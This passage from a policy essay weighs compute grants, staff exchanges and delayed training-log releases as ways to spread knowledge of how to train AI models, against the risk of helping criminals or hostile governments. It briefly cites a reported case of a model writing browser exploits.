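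More people could learn from logs and checkpoints if they also had computing time to practise with. A public consortium combined several of these measures when it trained the Swiss model in Krikorian's introduction on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Smaller projects would cost governments little. At $2 an hour, the computing for SmolLM3, including tests and debugging, would cost about $875,000. A public fund of $5 million a year could pay for the computing in five such projects, though not for the engineers. Five teams would then gain experience of a complete run, including its failures, that they could not get from a log.

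Staff exchanges probably transfer the most tacit knowledge per person but reach the fewest people. They also need a willing host, and a company that had stopped publishing to protect its lead probably would not invite outsiders into its training team. Governments would therefore have to arrange exchanges before releases stopped or rely on universities and public laboratories.

All these measures might also help dangerous people. For criminals, the weights are the greater danger, because most criminals want to use a model, not build one. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped to users. Somebody planning such an attack would gain little from a training log or a year at a public laboratory.

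The objection is stronger in the case of a hostile government that wants to train its own model. A log from a frontier run could save such a government months of work, and the developer could not take it back. Joint projects, exchanges and computing grants let organisers screen applicants, but screening can't reveal what people will do years later. South Africa's future laboratory heads worked on peaceful projects at Argonne before they joined a weapons programme.

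Practice on small models is easier to defend. A rich government can already pay for its own small runs and would gain little from a public programme, while a university or a small country might have no other way to learn. For the largest models, developers could wait a year or two before publishing their logs and remove details of dangerous data. Learners would still get much of the value, since similar faults can recur years later, as SmolLM3's engineers found.
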